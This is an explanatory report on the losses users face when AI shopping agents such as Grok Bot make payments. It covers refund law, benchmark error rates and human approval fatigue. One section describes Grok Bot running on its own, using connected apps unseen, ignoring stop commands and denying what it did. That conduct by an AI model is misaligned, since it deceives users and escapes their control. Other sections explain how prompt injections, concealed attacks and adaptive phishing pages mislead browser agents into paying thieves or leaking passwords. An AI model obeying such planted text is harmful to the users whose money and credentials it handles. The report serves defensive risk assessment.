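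US law only partly addresses these losses. The GENIUS Act, a federal stablecoin law that took effect in stages after July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens in response to a lawful order, which makes police requests more useful. But it doesn't give ordinary holders the right to have a mistaken payment reversed, and it creates nothing like the billing-error procedure for credit cards.

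Regulation E might cover some accounts where a company holds the customer's crypto. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed an interpretation that would have applied the regulation's protections to certain stablecoin and other digital-currency accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Courts can still decide the question themselves. In *Rider v. Uphold*, a case about a hacked exchange account, a federal judge in New York ruled in 2023 that cryptocurrency could count as "funds" under the law behind Regulation E.

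Exchange customers can cite that ruling after a hack, but it would do little for a PayBox user who approved a transfer with a passkey. The user would face the same question about authority as with a debit card, and with a self-custodial wallet there may be no financial institution for the duties to apply to. The CFPB's proposal wouldn't have settled the status of AI agents either.

Even a company that holds a customer's stablecoins may refuse responsibility for fraud. The Link wallet has a balance feature that stores USDC with Bridge, another Stripe company. Under Stripe's April terms, the user bears all risk of loss from that balance, including loss through fraudulent or unauthorised transactions. But in the same terms, Stripe promises to cover unauthorised payments from a debit card saved in Link.

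### How much recovery is worth

To apply the loss formula from the start with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of an agent's proposed payments are bad, the user catches half of those, and each one they miss puts $300 at risk. Before any recovery, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $300, or $3 per proposed payment.

| Share of the loss recovered | Expected loss per proposed payment | Expected loss over 200 proposed payments |
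|---|---|---|
| 90%, as might happen with a credit card | $0.30 | $60 |
| 75% | $0.75 | $150 |
| Nothing, as is usual with crypto | $3.00 | $600 |

The 90% figure is probably too optimistic for a user whose main problem is wrong items. Suppose half of the uncaught losses come from wrong items, and the user recovers 80% of that money. Another 30% come from undelivered goods, which are fully refunded, and the remaining 20% come from gift-card fraud, where the user recovers a quarter. The average recovery is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% + 0.2 × 25%, or 75%, and the expected loss is 75 cents.

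A crypto user can make up for the lack of refunds only by preventing more bad payments or exposing less money. To cut the expected loss from $3 to 30 cents, the user would have to catch 95% of bad payments instead of 50%, or keep $30 instead of $300 in the wallet that Grok can use. Limiting the wallet balance is much easier.

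## Experiments on whether AI shopping agents buy the right thing

Researchers can estimate how often agents propose bad payments (e in the loss formula) by giving them tasks in a controlled shop or market where the right answer is known and nobody is trying to cheat. No test of this kind seems to have been published for Grok Bot, so the evidence comes from other agents, some built on older models. Those agents rarely break a simple, explicit rule such as a budget, but they do much worse when a purchase has many requirements and the user has only hinted at some of them.

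### Wrong products and missed requirements

In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) built 662 shopping tasks from real Amazon products and reviews. In one task, a shopper wants a wireless charger. The request states some of the shopper's needs and hints at others. The rest are in a saved profile, or the shopper reveals them only if the agent asks the right question. The agent can search the catalogue, read reviews and question a scripted shopper, and has up to 100 steps to recommend one product. Tasks have ten requirements on average, and the agent passes if it picks the intended product or another that meets every requirement.

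The table shows how seven models did. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and completion rates that Du and colleagues report.

| Model | Right product | Wrong product | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 52.4% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 58.1% | 2.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 59.0% | 4.4% |
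| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 80.5% | 0% |

The third column matters most to someone worried about bad payments, because an agent that never reaches a decision wastes time but doesn't spend money. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was only ten points more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 chose the wrong product almost twice as often.

Many of these wrong products were near misses. GPT-5.4 met 81% of the individual requirements, but a product that misses even one, such as a charger in the wrong colour, fails the task. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements stated in the request, but only about 70% of those it had to find in the shopper's profile or by asking. Nearly every model read the profile, so the difficulty was in using the information. Grok Bot could likewise fail to use a shoe size stored in its memory, so it is safer to repeat the size in the request.

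Average accuracy across the seven models fell from 52% in tasks with at most one hinted requirement to 27% in tasks with three or more. Adding explicit requirements caused no similar drop. GPT-5.4 questioned the shopper in every task and Opus in at most a fifth of them, but asking more questions didn't solve the problem, and the models that asked early did no better on the hidden requirements.

A user who reads only the merchant and total in an approval request would usually miss these errors, because the wrong size or colour often costs the same as the right one and comes from the same shop. An order that goes over budget is easier to spot if the user remembers the limit, and tasks about staying within a budget after coupons were among the easiest for the models. A late delivery wouldn't show in the total, and the benchmark's six types of requirement don't include delivery dates.

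Agents can also buy the wrong number of items. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) covers eight agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each agent attempted 100 shopping trials, and 30% to 57% of its final baskets were exactly right, depending on the agent. The weakest agent, Qwen3-30B, made the fewest calls to the shop's tools and ran out of turns most often. Qwen3.5-35B found more of the wanted items than any other agent but also tended to add unwanted ones. A user could overlook an inexpensive addition, since an extra $6 in the total could pass for tax or shipping.

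The agent may quote the wrong total. In *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a test of everyday consumer tasks, the best model scored under 50% on shopping, and models tended to invent details such as prices. If the agent invented a price for a Link purchase, the limit the user approves would also be wrong.

### Where a product appears on the page

An agent that understands the request may still choose between suitable products for a poor reason. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and puts one product in the basket.

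Each of the first tests had a single right answer, determined by a budget, brand or colour in the instructions. The newest models almost never failed in 50 trials of each task for each product category. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the wrong colour 3.8% of the time. The researchers then made the eight listings identical except for price or rating, and asked the agent only to choose something that would suit a typical person.

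In another experiment, the researchers used 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They could then work out how much more a product with a better position or a badge could cost without losing sales.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
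|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the one listing that was 1% cheaper | 0.5% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Missed the one listing that was 10% cheaper | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Missed the one listing rated 0.1 stars higher | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Price rise offset by moving to the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Price rise offset by an "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |

The last two rows come from a conditional logit model, a standard way to estimate how features affect choices. A feature with coefficient β multiplies the odds that the agent picks a product by exp(β). For GPT-4.1, the "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 0.802, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.23. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its chance to about 20%. The coefficient of the logarithm of price is −1.612, so the badge can offset a price increase by a factor of exp(0.802 ÷ 1.612), or 1.645. A $20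 mousepad could therefore cost about $33 with the badge and be just as likely to be picked.

Preferring a product with an "Overall Pick" badge can be sensible, since a shop may award the badge for good reasons. A preference for the top row is harder to defend in this experiment, because the positions were random. In a real shop, the top row may hold better products or more profitable ones. A "Sponsored" badge slightly reduced a product's chance of being chosen by all three models, although an advertiser may still gain by getting a better position.

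The models sometimes gave odd explanations for missing the cheapest listing. In some cases a model treated all the products as identical. In others it identified the lower price but dismissed it as a display error, or preferred the "standard" price. These mistakes waste little money on a mousepad but could matter for a washing machine. Users couldn't spot them from the merchant and total, which don't show what the other listings cost.

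Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to also prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and reduced their preference for products labelled "Overall Pick", though some position bias remained. Position bias also persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list.

Sellers can exploit the agents' preferences without lying. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's title in each category, using only the product's true features. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter made the agents choose the product much more often. GPT-4.1 chose one mousepad 21.8 percentage points more often after the new title put its size, material and waterproofing first.

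Newer models don't always make better choices. When one listing was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 64% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated listing four times as often as Sonnet 3.7. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. Since Grok Bot picks a model for each task, its preferences could change between two identical orders.

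Two studies from 2026 suggest that the size of the bias depends heavily on the set-up. In one of them, *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do, but were least likely to inspect those in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to a lower reasoning effort, which limits how much they reason before answering. An agent set to lower effort to save money may therefore shop worse than the same model at full effort.

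*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much being listed first is worth as a percentage of a product's price. When prices were equal, every model chose the first product nearly all the time. But for the price-sensitive models, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price, or about $6 on a $180 pair of headphones. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, whose choices depended little on price.

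The 3.2% figure is far below the 91% and 113% that Allouah and colleagues found for a place in the top row. The models may explain part of the gap. The task may explain another part, since their mock shop displayed different brands with many competing features. Pictures may matter too, because in *A Cue's Hidden Price* the models almost always preferred the first product when they worked from images. Grok Bot shops through a browser, so the lower figure may not apply to it.

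### Accepting the first offer

Some purchases involve quotes or haggling instead of a fixed price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The researchers ran every experiment five times, with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

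They scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

Gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer wanted and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If the average price is $20, the value is $40. An agent that pays $18 for the right meal at a restaurant with the outdoor seating its customer wanted gains $22. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the agent loses $18. The total is $18 in both cases, so the customer can't tell from it whether the restaurant has outdoor seating.

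When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But as the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' combined gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the test probably understates what it could do. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

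The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They did so between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever accepted the third. This hurts the customer only if a later offer is better. If one plumber quotes $400 and another quotes $300 a minute later, an agent that pays at once wastes $100, and its user may not notice because the plumber is genuine and the price is believable. Asking the Bot to collect three quotes and report them before paying would at least let the user compare them.

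*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes GPT and Gemini models haggling over a camera. They generally ended up with a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and the average price was lowest when the buyer made the first offer.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded volunteers' real belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated and closed deals without checking back with them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

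Anthropic also ran a hidden comparison between models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, it ran four parallel versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two some people had the smaller Haiku 4.5 as their agent. People with Opus got objectively better results, but those with Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage. They knew the price of each deal but couldn't know what a better negotiator would have achieved.

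### How far the results apply to Grok Bot

Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of Grok's product choices, though it covers recommendations, not purchases. It compares the products that seven model configurations, including one of Grok, recommended in September. All seven had the same top pick in 28 of the 161 categories. Grok, for example, put Policygenius first for life insurance in all six versions of the question.

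Latent Space also found that models tend to favour their own makers' coding tools, and that Grok favours Cursor, whose business SpaceX has combined with its AI arm. The test doesn't establish why, and a preference in coding tools may not extend to products such as headphones. If Grok Bot did favour a related company's subscription, the merchant and total would look normal.

Reports from Grok Bot's users are closer to real use but much less systematic. VelvetShark's *Grok Bot after 67 real jobs* logs five days of work moved over from another agent. Grok Bot finished 40 of the jobs, needed help with 14 and failed at eight. These were one user's ordinary jobs and not a shopping test, so they are weak evidence of how often it buys the wrong thing. debbie.codes' *I sent Grok Bot to buy my gluten free beer* describes a successful order of two jumbo rolls, placed from a phone despite a spelling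 mistake in the request, but an error rate can't be estimated from one order.

Simulated shops leave out many of the difficulties of real ones. Allouah and colleagues' mock shop has no product pages, and Du and colleagues' agents use a catalogue instead of a browser, so neither test includes a form that times out or a pre-ticked warranty box. *AgenticShop* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for keeping agents within predefined platforms, whereas real shoppers explore the wider web.

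Real shops may not publish the facts an agent needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that about one in five of 555 shopping sites didn't let an agent that identified itself read the home page. Only about a third of 330 merchants published enough information for a ranked score, and among those, the full price including all charges was the detail most often missing. An agent that compares two shops by their listed prices could choose the more expensive one, and the user would see the final total only from that shop.

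Other differences could make Grok Bot perform better than these tests suggest. It may use newer models than those tested, Auto Review may stop some mistakes, and users can correct the Bot before it pays. Most of the experiments also involved no real money and measured only the agent's choice, so they don't show how many errors a careful person would have caught.

For these reasons, it would be wrong to put a benchmark's failure rate straight into the loss formula. The kind of task is a better guide to the risk of a wrong purchase. Reordering an ink cartridge by its model number resembles the tests with a stated brand or budget, where recent models almost never failed. A request like "Find me a good charger" is much more like the tasks where the best model chose the wrong product more than a quarter of the time.

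## Experiments with hidden instructions and fake shops

The shops in those experiments were honest. When someone tries to mislead shopping agents, the share of bad payments depends on the attacker's effort as well as the agent's skill. In tests published in 2026, the success rate of hidden instructions ranged from under 0.1% to over 90%, depending on the model, its safeguards and the attacker. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for hidden instructions against Grok Bot.

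### Why hidden instructions work

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. A shopping agent's sequence starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request, and it grows with every page the agent opens. The model works out its next step from the whole sequence. If the user asks for headphones and a product review contains an instruction to buy a gift card, the model can mistake that instruction for the user's because both are in the same sequence.

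Ordinary software can avoid this problem. A well-written program stores whatever a customer types in the name field of a web form as a name and never runs it as a command. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that a language model has no such safeguard built into its structure. Developers can label web pages as untrusted and train the model to ignore orders in them, which usually works. But this protection depends on what the model learned in training, so it can fail on an unfamiliar page.

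An agent can't ignore the text on a page, because it needs that text to find the price, size and delivery date. An attacker can therefore mislead it without giving it any instructions. For example, a page might falsely state that the maker has replaced the requested headphones with another product. A filter that only looks for instructions would miss this false claim.

Anthropic says agents that use browsers are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and because a misled agent can do a lot of damage by clicking buttons and filling in forms. An attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that reads those inboxes.

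### Success rates in browser tests

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures, though only for its own models. In its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes 110 web environments in which the agent always encountered an attack. The attacker had ten attempts in each, and software checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. "Auto mode" in the table is a set of safeguards that look for injected instructions in what the model reads and separately block dangerous actions.

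| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

These rates are much lower than the rate reported a year earlier. In August 2025, Willison (2025) noted that attacks on Anthropic's first browser agent had succeeded 23.6% of the time in 123 test cases, before the company added defences. The two sets of tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

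Attacks succeeded in none of the 110 environments. By a common statistical rule, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3 ÷ 110, or 2.7%, if the trials were independent. The attackers had also developed their methods against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and someone who could practise against the current model and its safeguards might do better.

An attack's success can also depend heavily on which model answers. Anthropic's software sometimes passes a request to an older model when the content triggers a safety filter. In the Fable 5.1 test without safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, which produced 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six of those attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 handled the whole task. The attempts that triggered the switch may have been unusual in other ways, but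 the gap is large. Grok Bot users can't see which model is working, so they wouldn't know if a weaker one had taken over at the checkout.

Reasoning before acting also seems to help agents resist attacks. A second test tried 200 attacks in each of 14 scenarios on agents that operated a computer through its screen. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time when the model reasoned first and 3.57% when it didn't. Attacks on Fable 5.1, which always reasons, succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%). Anthropic's extra check for injected instructions didn't lower that rate.

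### What a more determined attacker can do

Anthropic's coding tests show how much a measured attack success rate can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer on more varied attacks, and the rate for the same model on the same scenarios rose to 90.93%. With the check for injected instructions switched on, the rate was still 18.21%.

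Few criminals could practise so thoroughly on the exact task they planned to attack, and the test involved writing code rather than shopping. But the low figure depended on one attacker's skill as much as on the model's resistance, and so did the browser results.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that covers models from several companies. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, some of which try to cause unwanted financial transactions. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

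| Model | After one attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison may not be entirely even, because the companies' models ran with different safeguards. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0% overall but 4.1% in scenarios that involved operating a computer's screen, as Grok Bot does when it shops.

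Opus 5 scored better on an older version of this benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, less than half the later figure. Gray Swan added hundreds of new attacks between the two versions, so the date of a test matters to a user who reads that a model resists 98% of attacks. The same article cites OpenAI's admission that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

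The benchmark grew out of public competitions. Dziemian and colleagues' *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the total, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also met a test of concealment, so a user reading the agent's replies might not have noticed. The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

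Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models also worked on other models, at rates of 44% to 81%. Switching between models, as Grok Bot does, is therefore a weak defence. A model's resistance depended more on its family and training than on its general ability.

Web pages and emails are a greater worry than messages typed into the chat. According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

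### Attacks on shopping tasks and errors in scoring

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) is closer to ordinary shopping. It tests two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, on tasks from 12 product categories. To separate the effect of hidden instructions from mistakes the agents would make anyway, the researchers ran 60 cases three times each with an attack on the page and three times without. One of their two measures of failure was 16 to 27 percentage points higher under attack, depending on the agent and its model.

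Scoring is another source of error. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* examines one benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if it used the tool for something else. If an attack told the agent to pay a thief, the benchmark would count it as successful even if the agent only paid for the user's headphones. This method gave an attack success rate of 21.7% on recorded runs, but the true rate was 1.2%. Mistakes can also make agents look safer than they are. Another fault removed 91% of the attacks before the agent could read them, but they still counted as tests.

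How far an attack gets also matters. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) cites WASP, a test of web agents that distinguishes partial progress from reaching the attacker's goal. For example, a shopping agent might add a gift card to the basket, which costs the user nothing if another check stops the payment.

Agents can also receive different content from the same page. An agent that reads the page's code may see text that is invisible in a screenshot. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of 38,675 pairs of web pages, one with an attack and one without, notes that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter the attack. It adds that scores on its pages may not predict performance on real websites, where attackers may use different methods.

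### What outsiders have tested on Grok

Auto Review's main defence against hidden instructions is the rule that text from an email or web page "doesn't count as your request", in SpaceXSI's words. Auto Review resembles the part of Anthropic's auto mode that checks actions, but no one outside SpaceXSI seems to have published a test of it.

A researcher at the security company Adversa built a web page containing an injection that caused the Grok chatbot to leak a user's chats and personal information when the user asked for a summary. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Grok's developer learned of the attack in June, but it still got past Grok's ordinary defences when the article came out in August. The article doesn't give a success rate, and the chatbot is a separate product without Grok Bot's action checks.

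Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at the security company NewCore, tested Grok Bot itself, but for a different problem. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that the Bot started running on its own, used connected apps in the background and left no record in the chat. Telling it to stop had no effect, and it denied having done anything. It did ask before changing anything in an app. About a week after NewCore's report on 4 November, Cursor's dashboard gained a setting that lets team administrators turn off these background check-ins, which remain on by default.

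Hoorvitch didn't plant hidden instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often prompt injections succeed. The test is still relevant because a Bot that checks an inbox while its user sleeps can come across a hostile email the user never asked it to read.

A direct test would have Grok Bot make the same purchases on clean and hostile pages, once with Auto Review on and once with it off, and count the payments that went wrong. The figures for Claude and GPT models show what is possible with good defences, but we won't know how Grok Bot compares until someone runs such a test.

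### How a small risk adds up

If each exposure to an attack has a chance p of success, and exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% chance and 100 exposures, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
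| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Anthropic once reported that 1% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described that rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

An exposure here means encountering an attack, and most web pages don't contain one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Bot reads 50 pages a day, that one page in 10,000 contains an attack and that 1% of attacks work. The chance of a successful attack is then one in a million per page and about 1.8% over a year. One user could reasonably accept that risk, especially if a payment limit kept the loss small. But among a million users, about 18,000 would be successfully attacked at least once, so criminals would still have a good reason to try.

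Real attack attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, operating a computer. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98% after 20 attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200. The attacks succeeded easily on some tasks and never on others. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

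The same clustering could hurt users as a group. A hostile page that works on one Bot will probably work on many others that use the same model, so losses could mount quickly before the company updated its defences.

### Fake shops and phishing pages

A fake shop can fool an AI without using hidden instructions. In 2025, the security company Guardio tested the AI company Perplexity's Comet, a browser that can act for its user. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes the danger as a scam that only has to fool the user's AI.

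Guardio made a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. The shop had an odd logo and the wrong web address. According to Tom's Guide's *AI browsers can’t tell legitimate websites from malicious ones*, an AI coding app had produced the shop in seconds, and Comet put the watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and paid without asking for confirmation. When Guardio repeated the test, Comet sometimes refused.

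The researchers took Comet straight to the fake shop, which is a harder task than most shoppers would give it. The test therefore doesn't show how often an agent would find such a shop by itself. It also doesn't provide a success rate, but its results varied, so one safe purchase is poor evidence that the next will be safe.

In another test, Guardio sent an email that claimed to come from the bank Wells Fargo and linked to a real phishing page, which imitates a login page to steal passwords. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet followed the link and entered the user's bank username and password. Grok Bot's Vault hides saved passwords from the model, but that wouldn't help if the software filled one into a fake page. Password managers usually prevent this by comparing the site's address with the saved one. SpaceXSI's approvals page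 doesn't specify whether Vault does the same.

Guardio later studied scam pages that adapt to the agent. AI browsers often describe what they are doing and what looks suspicious as they work. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* explains that an attacker who can read this commentary can use it to improve a scam page until the agent stops objecting. NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* reports that it took under four minutes to lead Comet into a phishing scam. An attacker could refine the page in private and then use it against other people with the same browser.

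*AgenticBlabbering* also points out that a page can change after the agent has read it and before it clicks. The button that led to a $180 order may now lead to something else. Link's limit on the amount would still hold, because Link checks the charge itself and doesn't rely on what the agent read.

Browsers warn users about known phishing pages, but they miss many. In a comparison by the security company LayerX, Microsoft's Edge did best, at 54% accuracy, and Comet was far behind. Scammers can also put up a new page faster than anyone can add the old one to a blocklist.

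### What each payment control would stop

A successful injection can change what the Bot buys, who it buys from, where the purchase is sent or what the Bot tells the user. The table shows how the documented controls apply to each change. The entries for Auto Review are judgements based on its design, since no test results exist.

| What changes | Spend limit | Merchant limit | Auto Review | Passkey approval |
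|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item | Stops it only if the total is too high | No help if the same shop sells both items | Probably stops it if the item clearly differs from the request | Helps if the user sees the real item |
| The seller | Stops it only if the total is too high | Stops it if the agent didn't choose the permitted shop | More likely to stop it if the user named a shop | Helps if the user notices the wrong shop |
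| The delivery address | No help | No help | May stop it if the user gave an address | Little help with Link, whose request has no address field |
| The explanation | No help | No help | Unclear | No help, because the user may be relying on it |

With Link, an attack that changes only the delivery address would probably be the hardest to notice, because everything in the spend request would match what the user wanted. The shop's confirmation email is a better check than the Bot's summary, since the shop writes it and usually includes the address. A user who reads it promptly may be able to cancel before the order ships.

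If the Bot mistakes a fake shop for Walmart, the request will probably name Walmart and show a believable price. The web address in the request may be the only visible clue, and it is worth reading in full because a fake address often contains the real shop's name.

A card saved in Vault can be used without a passkey request, so none of the "helps" entries in the last column of the table apply. An attack could also cause several purchases before the user looked at the account. A Secure Form lets the user check the basket first, but a user who fills one in at a fake shop gives a thief the real card number.

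Grok Bot's email rules could make stolen gift cards harder to collect. When the Bot buys a gift card, the shop usually emails the code, and a thief then needs the Bot to pass it on. According to SpaceXSI, the Bot always needs the user's approval to forward an email from its own address, and any email it writes in response to an incoming message stays a draft until the user sends it. A thief might still get the code another way, for example by having the Bot enter the thief's email address as the recipient at the shop.

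A user who approves every PayBox transaction in the Grok chatbot can at least see a changed recipient. In the autonomous setting, a spending cap limits how much a thief can take but doesn't prevent the theft, and restricting transactions to particular contracts helps only if the theft requires a different contract.

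## Evidence on whether people catch bad payment requests

An approval request protects users only if they notice when a request is bad. In three experiments published in 2026, people who reviewed agents' requests approved between 24% and 86% of the bad ones. The share varied with what the screen showed, how many requests had come before and what the researchers counted as bad. These experiments are the best available guide to c in the loss formula, the fraction of bad payments that the user catches, although none of them put participants' own money at risk.

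### What a human check can add

A user and an agent who both check a payment can catch more errors than either would alone, even though both checks are imperfect. The user often knows things that the agent doesn't, such as that the saved address is out of date or that a partner bought the same charger yesterday. A person and a model may also make different mistakes. For example, text too faint for a human to see can mislead a model but not the person checking the total.

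Approval also creates a record of who agreed to a payment and when. The record makes it easier to work out what happened, but it can count against the user in a dispute.

People who supervise an agent avoid some traps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent called Operator, on websites with manipulative designs, such as ones that might push a shopper towards an unwanted extra. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a later review of this line of research, reports that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and demanded more mental effort.

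### How attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. Security researchers studied it long before AI agents existed. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell tested versions of a consent dialog on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it.

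People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through a quarter or less of malware and phishing warnings. The design of a warning and the danger it describes can therefore make a large difference to whether people heed it.

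The same problem also occurs with AI agents, where it is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

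Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

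The testers were working on a practice project, so they lost nothing by making a mistake. Someone about to spend $2,000 of their own money on a laptop would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% is probably a better guide for shoppers than either figure alone, because it compares people doing the same kind of work.

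The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. This result may not apply to Grok Bot, whose Auto Review has no published accuracy figure, or to mistakes that only the buyer would recognise, such as the wrong shoe size.

Tired users also turn off the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Grok Bot's "Always allow" button gives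 impatient shoppers a similar way to stop the requests.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Most requests from a competent agent are fine, so a careful person should approve most of them. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

Approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − c)

Here b is the fraction of requests that are bad, f is the fraction of good requests that the user refuses, and c is again the fraction of bad requests that the user catches. If 1% of requests are bad, a user who catches all of them and refuses 2% of the good ones after a change of mind approves 97% of requests overall. A user who catches none of the bad requests and refuses 3% of the good ones also approves 97%, so the same approval rate is possible with full protection or with none.

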